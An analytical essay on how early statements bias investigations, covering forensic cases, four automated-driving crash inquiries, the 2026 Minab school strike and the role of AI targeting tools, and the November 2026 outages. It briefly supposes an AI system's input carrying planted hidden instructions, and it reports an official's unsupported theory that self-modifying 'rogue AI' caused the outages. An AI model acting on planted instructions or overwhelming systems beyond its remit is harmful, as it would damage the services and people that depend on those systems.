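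Whether expertise helps is less settled than much of the literature suggests. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that experience does not reduce bias and can increase it, because experts rely more on expectations and mental shortcuts. But Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study, the mock crime scene study, that directly compared forensic experts with novices. Curley and colleagues found that people who were better at recognising faces were no less susceptible to bias, but only one of their 195 participants scored high enough to count as exceptional. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that experts are immune, but not to conclude that they are more susceptible than everyone else.

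### How one claim spreads through an investigation

Dror lists eight sources of bias. Three relate to the case: the evidence, which may be upsetting; reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint; and contextual information, such as a criminal record. Four relate to the person examining it: expectations from past cases, pressure from the organisation, training, and personal beliefs. The last is human nature, including selective attention and the wish for a settled answer. A minister's statement about a crash is contextual information for the engineer who reads it, and if the minister runs the engineer's department, it is also organisational pressure.

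Organisations usually rely on several layers of checking to catch such errors. If the police have the wrong theory, the laboratory should contradict it, and if the laboratory is wrong too, the prosecutor should notice. This works only if the layers are independent. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches one layer after another. For example, police tell a crime scene investigator that a death was a suicide, then give the same briefing to the pathologist who performs the autopsy. In a bias snowball, each person influenced by the information adds their own judgement, and the next person receives both. The pathologist would then hear the police theory and also that the crime scene investigator had found nothing to contradict it, without knowing that the theory had limited the investigator's search.

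The case of Brandon Mayfield illustrates both. After bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner matched it to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners and an expert from outside the Bureau agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that the print was not his, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested him in May. It released him two weeks later, after the Spanish police had matched the print to another man.

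The cascade occurred during verification. The FBI's verifier knew that a colleague had already made an identification, so his agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. Dror reports that an Oregon court applied the same reasoning to a different case in April 2024. It barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because that examiner had known the conclusion before starting work.

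There were also signs that bias snowballed in the Mayfield case. The US Justice Department's Inspector General, who reviewed the case in 2006, found that examiners had begun to see features in the Madrid print that were really in Mayfield's. Dror and colleagues describe suspicion of Muslims as one of the pressures surrounding terrorism cases at the time, but the Inspector General found that the examiners did not know Mayfield was a Muslim when they first made the match. They learned this, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist, from the investigation that the match set off. The Inspector General thought these facts had probably made them less willing to reconsider the match.

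The two prints were unusually similar, so a verifier who knew nothing of the first result might have made the same mistake, though this can't be tested. There is stronger evidence that the early identification influenced the inquiry in the weeks after the Spanish report, when the FBI kept to its conclusion despite having a specific reason to doubt it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A cascade also misleads readers of the final report, because they see several sources agreeing and count each one as independent support.

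Suppose an investigator initially thinks a software fault is as likely as not to have caused a failure, which is odds of 1:1. The company then attributes the failure to a software fault, and the investigator considers such a statement four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 4:1, a probability of 80%. A regulator then reports the same cause. If the regulator examined the evidence separately and is as reliable as the company, the odds rise to 16:1, or 94%. But if the regulator merely repeated the company's statement, it would have done so whatever the cause was, so its report adds no information and the probability stays at 80%.

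Many second opinions fall between these extremes. Suppose the regulator's staff adopt the company's conclusion half the time and otherwise examine the evidence for themselves, blaming software in 80% of the cases where it was responsible and 20% of those where it was not. They will then agree with the company 90% of the time if the company is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the company is right by only 1.5, to 6:1, or a probability of 86%. To judge how much weight to give a second report, readers therefore need to know how likely its writers were to disagree.

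In an example from Dror, a DNA analyst learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and this affects the analyst's reading of an unclear sample. The jury then hears from both the eyewitness and the analyst, whose conclusion partly reflects the eyewitness's identification. Witnesses can be influenced in the same way. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites experiments in which eyewitnesses changed their identifications after learning that a suspect had confessed, and people who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support. The confession then appears to have far more corroboration than it does.

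### When context is useful

Some practitioners object that background information makes their decisions more accurate, and sometimes it does. Curley and colleagues showed participants short clips of a person walking down a corridor, followed by a face. Before some of the decisions, participants read a statement, supposedly from someone with exceptional face-recognition skills, that the face did or did not match. When the face did match and the statement said so, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster. But investigators who receive a hint do not yet know whether it is correct.

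Withholding information from forensic examiners can also do harm. The Open University's *CSI*, an article on bias in crime scene work, describes a rape and murder case in which detectives told a laboratory to test the evidence only for semen. The examiners missed blood that later proved integral to the case. Researchers have used this example to argue that ignorance of the context can be worse than bias. However, the detectives' instruction probably reflected a theory about what evidence would matter, so the laboratory was limited by their preconceptions as well as by its lack of information about the case.

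Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, side firmly with those who would restrict examiners' access to irrelevant context. They cite William Thompson's mathematical model of how examiners' decisions affect verdicts. If irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

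Suppose, using invented figures, that an examiner declares a match for 80% of prints that come from the suspect and 2% of those that don't. A match is then 40 times as likely if the suspect left the print. If hearing of a confession makes the examiner less demanding, the figures might become 90% and 10%. The examiner now catches more guilty people, but a match is only nine times as likely if the suspect left the print. A jury that still treats a match as nearly conclusive will convict more innocent people.

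This argument is persuasive for a specialist whose report other people will combine with the rest of the evidence. If a fingerprint examiner has already taken a confession into account, the jury will count it again. Stewart and Kukucka similarly warn that an examiner can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. The argument is weaker for someone leading an accident investigation, who has to combine all the evidence and so needs to know what the company and the witnesses said and how the system has failed before.

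The same information can also help investigators decide where to look but bias their judgement of what they find. If a chief executive says that hackers planted hidden instructions in an AI system's input, an engineer has good reason to search the input for them. But the statement should not make the engineer more likely to read an ambiguous line of text as an attack. Linear sequential unmasking tries to separate these uses by having people record a judgement of the raw evidence before they learn what others think.

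### From forensic evidence to AI traces

None of these experiments involved an AI trace, the recorded sequence of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. Sunde and Dror's experiment is the closest, because their examiners also had to find relevant items in a large body of digital records. Engineers reading a trace have similar freedom to decide where to look and what to count as significant, and Dror argues that bias has more opportunity to affect a decision when the examiner has more discretion. Engineers who have heard an official explanation will therefore probably notice somewhat different things in a trace from those who have not. The size of that difference is unknown, especially since the confession had so little effect on the digital examiners.

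Engineers have some advantages over fingerprint examiners. They can search a trace for a particular phrase or action, and they can sometimes rerun the failed case with one component changed. Such a test could refute a mistaken theory in a way that re-examining a smudged print cannot. But engineers still have to choose which component to change first, and the experiments on collecting evidence suggest that an early explanation could affect that choice. Those experiments did not measure how long people keep believing a theory after a test contradicts it.

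Engineers may also face pressures that the experiments left out. A fingerprint examiner in a study loses nothing by disagreeing with a note about a confession, while an engineer may have to contradict an employer who has already spoken to the press. Van den Eeden and colleagues gave people a single piece of information before a single examination, but after a real failure an engineer may hear the same claim many times over several weeks from managers, journalists and colleagues. Repetition and pressure could both increase the effect, but these experiments measured neither.

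Automated tools are another untested influence. An engineer may ask an AI model to summarise a long trace and suggest the most likely cause. The results from the shuffled fingerprint lists suggest that the engineer will give the most attention to whichever cause the tool ranks first, whether or not that cause deserves it. The face-recognition scores suggest that a high ranking could make an explanation look more plausible without changing the engineer's final choice. If the tool's input also includes the company's announcement, its answer may repeat the announcement, and the engineer could mistake this for an independent opinion.

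## What happened to first statements in automated-driving crashes?

After an automated car crashes, someone in authority often names a cause within days, and a separate body publishes its findings months or years later. Comparing the two shows whether the first statement was right. Showing that it influenced anyone usually requires records of people relying on it or acting differently because of it.

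Four American crashes have unusually full records. They are well known partly because the first accounts proved wrong or incomplete, while early statements that turn out to be right attract little attention. These four cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often first statements are wrong.

| Crash | First statement | Evidence behind it | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018 | Police chief, 19 March: hard to avoid, and Uber probably not at fault | Exterior video and the operator's account | The operator was distracted, and Uber's poor safety culture contributed |
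| Spring, Texas, 17 April 2021 | Constable, by 18 April: nobody was in the driver's seat | An empty driver's seat after the crash | The owner was driving, drunk and too fast |
| Mountain View, California, 23 March 2018 | Tesla, 10 April: only the driver's inattention could explain it | Data from the car, the weather and remarks by the family | Autopilot steered the car out of its lane, and the driver was distracted |
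| San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | Cruise, 3 October: its robotaxi stopped at once after hitting a pedestrian | A 14-second video that ended too soon | The robotaxi moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the first three crashes. Its final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains its ground rules. The agency determines the "probable cause" of an accident, lists contributing factors and recommends safety measures. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

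### Tempe, 2018

An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave interviews. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) quotes her as saying it was "very clear" that the collision would have been difficult to avoid, whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir was more tentative about blame. AZ Bike Law records her saying "I suspect preliminarily" that Uber was probably not at fault, and the local radio station KTAR reported that she would not rule out charges against the operator.

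Moir was therefore firmest on whether anyone could have prevented the crash, though she had little evidence about it. She relied on exterior video from the car and on Vasquez's account that Herzberg had appeared "like a flash". But the car had also recorded what its sensors detected, and an inward-facing camera had recorded where Vasquez was looking.

The NTSB used these records to reconstruct the crash. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it never identified her as crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

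The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that she was in the car's path. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency because the company was worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

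Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely monitored the remaining one, and turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. The NTSB's other contributing factors included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Moir was partly right about the pedestrian, but wrong that the crash would have been hard to avoid.

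Her remarks don't seem to have stopped her own officers from investigating thoroughly. In a 300-page report released that June, Tempe police concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road, and found that she had glanced down more than 200 times in 22 minutes (KJZZ, *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash*, 2018). They would have had little reason to count her glances if they had considered the matter settled.

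Tempe's police chief, Moir, had said "I suspect preliminarily", but the San Francisco Chronicle's headline, as later quoted by the Phoenix New Times, was much stronger, saying that an "early probe shows no fault by Uber". Techdirt's *Tempe Police Chief Indicates The Uber Self-Driving Car Probably Isn't At Fault* cited Moir's view as the reason that worries about automated cars were about to "look silly". This is direct evidence that a first statement affected coverage, though it does not show how many readers went on believing it. Moir later said that her department does not determine fault in collisions at all.

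The prosecutors' decisions are harder to interpret. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. Polk (2019) agreed only to decide on charges. She found "no basis" for holding Uber criminally liable and referred Vasquez's conduct for further investigation (Insurance Journal, 2019). Her agreement with Moir about Uber does not show that Moir influenced her. If she had accepted Moir's whole account, she would have had little reason to pursue Vasquez either. Instead, her office wanted a video analysis to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when (Voice Media Group, 2019), a question Moir had treated as settled.

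Polk cleared Uber of criminal liability eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her decision, since a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, notes that the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the term, which was due to end in July 2026. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and never faced charges. Criminal blame therefore fell on Vasquez, who, by Moir's first account, could have done little to prevent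 the crash.

### Spring, 2021

On the night of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a suburban road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned. Both men in it died. Mark Herman, the local constable, said investigators were "100-percent certain" that no one had been in the driver's seat at impact, according to Carscoops. He did not mention Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in that remark, but there are few other explanations for a car moving with no one in the driver's seat. A television reporter wrote that the car might have been in self-driving mode.

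The driver's seat was empty after the crash, and the owner's body was in the back. The body's position was good evidence of where he died, but weaker evidence of where he had been sitting when the car hit the tree. Herman's certainty depended on the assumption that nobody had moved after the impact.

The NTSB undermined that assumption within about three weeks. It often publishes a preliminary report that gives facts without naming a cause. In the Spring report, the NTSB (2021) warned readers to draw no conclusions about the cause, then described footage from the owner's home security camera that showed him getting into the driver's seat and the car pulling away. The car travelled only about 550 feet before leaving the road. Investigators had also taken a similar Tesla to the site and found that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was not available on that stretch.

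The NTSB released its final report in February 2023. According to Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, the car's data recorder showed that someone had been using the accelerator in the last five seconds before the crash and that the driver's seat belt was fastened. The car had reached 67 mph on a road where its adaptive cruise control would not have gone above 30. The owner's blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit. The NTSB concluded that he had been driving and had moved to the back seat after the crash. It attributed the crash to excessive speed and his loss of control while drunk.

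Herman's statement may have given the NTSB a reason to test Autopilot on that road, but the agency had already investigated several crashes involving the system and would probably have tested it anyway. At most, the statement prompted the test, and the result went against what people had inferred from the statement. The clearest influence was again on news coverage, which discussed the possibility of a driverless Tesla before anyone had examined the car's data.

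### Mountain View, 2018

Walter Huang died on 23 March 2018 when his Tesla Model X crashed on a highway in Mountain View with Autopilot on. Four days later Tesla said that it did "not yet have any idea what caused it" and would share nothing further until the investigation was over. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) gives a timeline of how Tesla abandoned that restraint. On 30 March Tesla announced that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. On 10 April, after his family hired lawyers, Tesla blamed Huang for the crash.

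In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), Tesla argued that the day was clear, with several hundred feet of visibility, so "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that Huang was not paying attention. It added that, according to his family, Huang had told them Autopilot was unreliable at that exact spot. Tesla treated this as evidence against Huang, because he had used Autopilot there anyway, but it also suggested that Autopilot had a recurring problem at the crash site.

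The statement broke the rules of the NTSB's party system. The agency relies on outside organisations for technical help, so it can make a manufacturer a "party" to an investigation if the company can supply qualified staff. Parties receive information during early fact-gathering so that they can address urgent hazards before the final report. Auto Connected Car News (2018) reproduces the agency's example, an urgent recommendation issued in March 2018 after a sightseeing helicopter crashed in New York.

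In return, a party signs an agreement not to release investigative information or comment on the findings without consulting the NTSB. Until the agency adopts its final report, only its staff may publish findings, and only as verified facts. The NTSB's reason, quoted by ISHN, is that incomplete information often leads to "speculation and incorrect assumptions about the probable cause". The rule mainly protects the public and anyone else who learns about the inquiry through the press. Investigators can still hear a company's theory, because its engineers work alongside them.

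On 6 April, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had reminded Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, of the agreement. In a letter from Sumwalt on 12 April, the NTSB (2018) removed Tesla from the investigation because the company's statement was incomplete and "speculated as to the cause". Tesla remained in two other NTSB investigations. The company said it had withdrawn voluntarily, to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. It accused the NTSB of releasing partial information to the media while silencing Tesla for the 12 to 24 months an investigation takes, and said it would complain to Congress.

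Tesla's objection to the delay was reasonable, because the agreement required the company to stay quiet for two years while a family's lawyers and outside commentators were free to talk. Its other argument was weaker. Tesla said that cars with Autopilot hardware had one death per 320 million miles, compared with one per 86 million for all vehicles in the United States. This comparison includes miles driven with Autopilot off, compares Teslas with much older and cheaper cars, and has no bearing on what happened to Huang.

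In February 2020 the NTSB found that the probable cause involved both the car and the driver. Because of its limitations, Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and into the area that separates the highway from an exit. Huang did not respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver attention also contributed to the crash. Tesla was right that Huang was inattentive, but wrong to treat this as a complete explanation, because Autopilot had made the steering error that an attentive driver might have corrected.

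The NTSB agreed with Tesla about inattention but doesn't appear to have simply adopted the company's view. Its finding also included the phone game and the steering error, neither of which Tesla had mentioned. Removing Tesla from the formal inquiry may have deprived investigators of some technical help, but there is no sign that it changed the result.

In all three investigations, the NTSB went beyond the first account by using evidence that the speaker had lacked or left out. It also had more time than a police chief facing reporters, and no lawsuit to defend. But it was not fully independent of the companies. In Tempe, Uber supplied the playback of what the car's sensors had detected. An agency that first sees the evidence through the company is easier to mislead, as regulators found in San Francisco.

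### San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then started moving again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced this second movement to a software error that placed the pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it. As a result, the car tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not treat this as a place to stop.

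The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what Cruise told people afterwards, and Cruise (2024) filed it with a California regulator. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. But their clients were Cruise and GM, and they did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that they wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions. The messages they quote are good evidence of what Cruise's staff knew and when, but their conclusions about motive deserve more caution.

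Cruise was responding to an incomplete first statement. San Francisco's fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident. Cruise had a video proving that the Nissan hit her first, and its executives focused on publicizing this. "We are drowning," one wrote about the headlines. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff, not yet knowing that the claim was misleading, drafted a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi had come "to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian.

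At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. Senior leaders discussed this at a 6:45 meeting and considered changing the company's public statement. According to one person interviewed, they decided that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Staff kept giving reporters the line about a complete stop well into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Cruise did not remove the line from its talking points until 13 October, a week after Forbes reported the dragging.

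This is the clearest record of influence in the four cases, but the influence was on what Cruise told the public. The engineers still discovered the dragging about six hours after the crash and presented a chart of the car's movements to senior leaders by early afternoon.

The fire department's announcement also provoked Cruise into trying to correct the early stories, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that this effort shaped how the company communicated with government officials. At 1:22 a.m. Cruise's head of government affairs suggested first showing regulators a clip that would "establish clear fault of human driver". Cruise's account of the Nissan's role was true, and Exponent thought a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But it also thought an attentive driver would not have driven on after the impact without checking what had happened.

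Cruise met four groups of officials on 3 October. Its staff gave each group an overview and tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but never raised the dragging themselves. They recalled connection problems in the meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In the fourth meeting, with the city's transport agency, police and fire department, the video played properly and the dragging came up.

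These meetings are the closest thing to a comparison group in the four cases. All the officials heard an account that left out the dragging, but those who could see the video clearly still noticed it, which suggests that access to the evidence mattered more than Cruise's framing. The comparison is loose because police and firefighters had also been at the scene and may have known more than the other officials. A Cruise executive also recalled that the mayor's adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about the dragging.

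The DMV said instead that the video shown at its meeting had ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish which video he had shown. Fortune (2024) also cites documents seen by Bloomberg News in which Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped. Cruise's chief legal officer later told a colleague that both the company and the DMV had been focused on whether the robotaxi caused the first contact. If so, the argument over the Nissan may have drawn the regulators' attention away from the end of the video. But the legal officer was explaining why the DMV had just suspended his company's permit, so he had a reason to place some of the responsibility on the DMV.

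Cruise's omission of the dragging did not mislead either regulator for long. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Yet it had left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and included it in the third, on 3 November, only after GM pressed it to.

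Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The Justice Department was already investigating by then, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The false report probably had little effect on what NHTSA knew, because Cruise had sent the agency the full video about an hour before filing the first version of the report.

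## What happens when officials blame or clear AI early?

In most of the driving cases, an independent agency eventually published findings that anyone could compare with the first statement. Two disputes from 2026 still lack such findings. After a US missile strike on an Iranian school, the president blamed Iran, many commentators blamed AI, and a news report then cleared AI, all while the military's inquiry was open. After several computer outages in November, the US homeland security secretary said he believed AI was behind them. No public evidence shows that the claims about AI changed what investigators found in either case. But the claims encouraged people to ask whether AI or humans were at fault, which is a poor question if both contributed.

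### Who struck the school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once belonged to the base.

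US military investigators suspected almost from the start that US forces had bombed the school. According to FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026), Reuters cited two unnamed officials on 5 March as saying that investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, though new evidence might still clear them. A White House spokeswoman replied that the inquiry had reached no conclusions.

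Two days later President Trump told reporters, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." The only reason he gave was that Iranian munitions are inaccurate. He then dropped the qualification and said, "It was done by Iran." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, did not repeat the claim and said the military was investigating. An unnamed US official told The Intercept (2026) that Iran clearly had not struck the school.

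On 8 March an Iranian news agency posted a video of a missile hitting the compound next to the school. Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that the missile looked like a Tomahawk, which the United States uses and Iran is not known to have. The next day Trump said that Iran "also has some Tomahawks". When a reporter asked why nobody else in the government was blaming Iran, he answered, "Because I just don't know enough about it." He also promised to accept the inquiry's findings.

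Trump made his claim far too early, when the available evidence already pointed the other way. He never clearly withdrew it. On 8 May he said responsibility was "under study" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says deadly strike on Iranian elementary school still ‘under study’*, 2026). On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

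### From blaming AI to clearing it

While Trump was blaming Iran, other people were blaming AI, which the US military had used heavily in the campaign. The military's main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield and suggested how US units could attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The military used Maven alongside Claude, a large language model made by the AI company Anthropic.

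People suspected Claude because the military was using it. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Angelo (2026) relayed a report on 3 March that the military had used Claude in the attack on Iran, even though Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Defense One (2026) connected the questions about the school to earlier reports that planners had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also cited a Pentagon logistics programmer who had described growing use of "a Claude-based system". None of this linked Claude to the choice of the school as a target.

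Claude was also in the news because Anthropic had forbidden its use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the administration had called the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued on 9 March. People looking for a culprit therefore had a well-known AI system they could blame.

Two newspapers published much better evidence on 11 March. The New York Times (2026) reported the military's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school a military target. Satellite images showed that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and that a sports field had appeared on the asphalt. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error.

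The inquiry had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame for the strike. Officials told the newspaper that this was unlikely and that the strike probably reflected human error. The newspaper noted that Claude did not create targets directly, although it worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. "Unlikely" was a reasonable word because the inquiry had looked at the possibility but had not yet traced how the old data reached Central Command.

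The Washington Post's account, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, was less conclusive. One person familiar with the strike said the building had been identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether the military had confused the two. The Post also reported that Maven had suggested targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defense official warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades. He said he would be surprised if the site was not already on one.

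On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) made a firmer claim in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. These sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for missing changes to the site and public information about the school. Albergotti called this an error that AI would be unlikely to make, and concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

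This was good evidence that people had made mistakes, but much weaker evidence that AI had played no part. Much of the account described how the military normally chooses targets. The compound would "likely" have been on an old list, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer check of the satellite images. AI could have spotted the school if someone had asked it to, but that is little evidence of what Maven did with a site that the database had already labelled as military.

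People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that AI had played a part in the targeting, according to a summary by EconoTimes. They said military records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software had ordered or carried out the strike.

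EconoTimes is a weak source for such an important account, but O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, lists similar reported causes, including outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All of this still depends on anonymous officials. In mid-October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the review until after the 3 November midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

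The later account does not contradict the March reports of human error, only the "not AI" part of "humans, not AI". It also does not show that those who suspected Claude were right, because it describes over-reliance on Maven, and nobody has published evidence of what Claude contributed to this recommendation, if anything.

### Did the president's claim affect the inquiry?

The timing allows a rough comparison of the investigators' view before and after Trump's claim. Reuters reported on 5 March that investigators suspected US forces, Trump blamed Iran on 7 March, and by 11 March the preliminary finding was that US forces were responsible. If his claim put pressure on the investigators, it did not change their view of whose missile it was.

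Trump's attempts to avoid blame may have made the investigators' work harder. The New York Times reported that the attempts had "complicated the inquiry" and that officials who had seen the findings were uneasy enough to insist on anonymity. It did not report that anyone had dropped a line of investigation.

By early July, nobody had ordered the intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately, according to CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In this review, the third stage of the military's assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available intelligence to explain what happened. The first two stages, which establish basic facts such as whether the missile hit its intended target, were finished within a week. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with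 the service members involved, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have learned from the interviews.

One reason, according to a source, was that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the country's nuclear capabilities, and a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment then undermined that claim. The White House and Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director lost his job.

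This comes close to being a record that can show influence, because it identifies a missing step and a reason for it. But the reason concerns a presidential claim about a different attack. It suggests that officials had learned what could happen to people whose analysis contradicts the president, which could have discouraged them even if he had said nothing about Minab.

Another source gave an innocent explanation for the delay, saying that the DIA could not carry out its review while a general from outside Central Command was investigating the case for the military. The general's investigation produced findings in April, but the mistakes went back years and needed further study. One or both explanations could be true. The election and the prospect of a war crimes finding also gave the Pentagon reasons to delay.

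Meanwhile, Central Command had already tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether these changes are the right remedy depends on the cause. Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person, The Decoder reports. Such a check could have identified the school because it draws on separate information. A tool that read the same outdated database would only have repeated the label, which might have made reviewers more confident in it.

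### The November outages

The second dispute began with three failures in five days. Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world on Thursday 12 November. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. On Monday 16 November, problems at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and payments.

That evening Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested on Fox News that AI had caused the outages. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its term for AI. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin got the idea from a contact in the technology industry whom he refused to name. The contact thought that programs able to write and repair their own code could overwhelm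 systems that could not keep up. In the same interview Mullin said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

Mullin presented his theory as a belief, but he cited no evidence that anyone could check. As with the Tempe police chief's remarks, the coverage soon made the claim sound more certain than Mullin had. One headline on Lichtenberg's article said the White House was starting to "admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". "Admit" implies that Mullin had inside knowledge, but he was passing on a guess and had nearly ruled out an attack.

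Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, also treated the interview as an acknowledgement. He told Fortune that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. His doubt about the investigations was fair, but it was also a reason to doubt the AI theory.

The organisations concerned gave more specific explanations.

| Outage | Explanation from the company or contractor | What this leaves open |
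|---|---|---|
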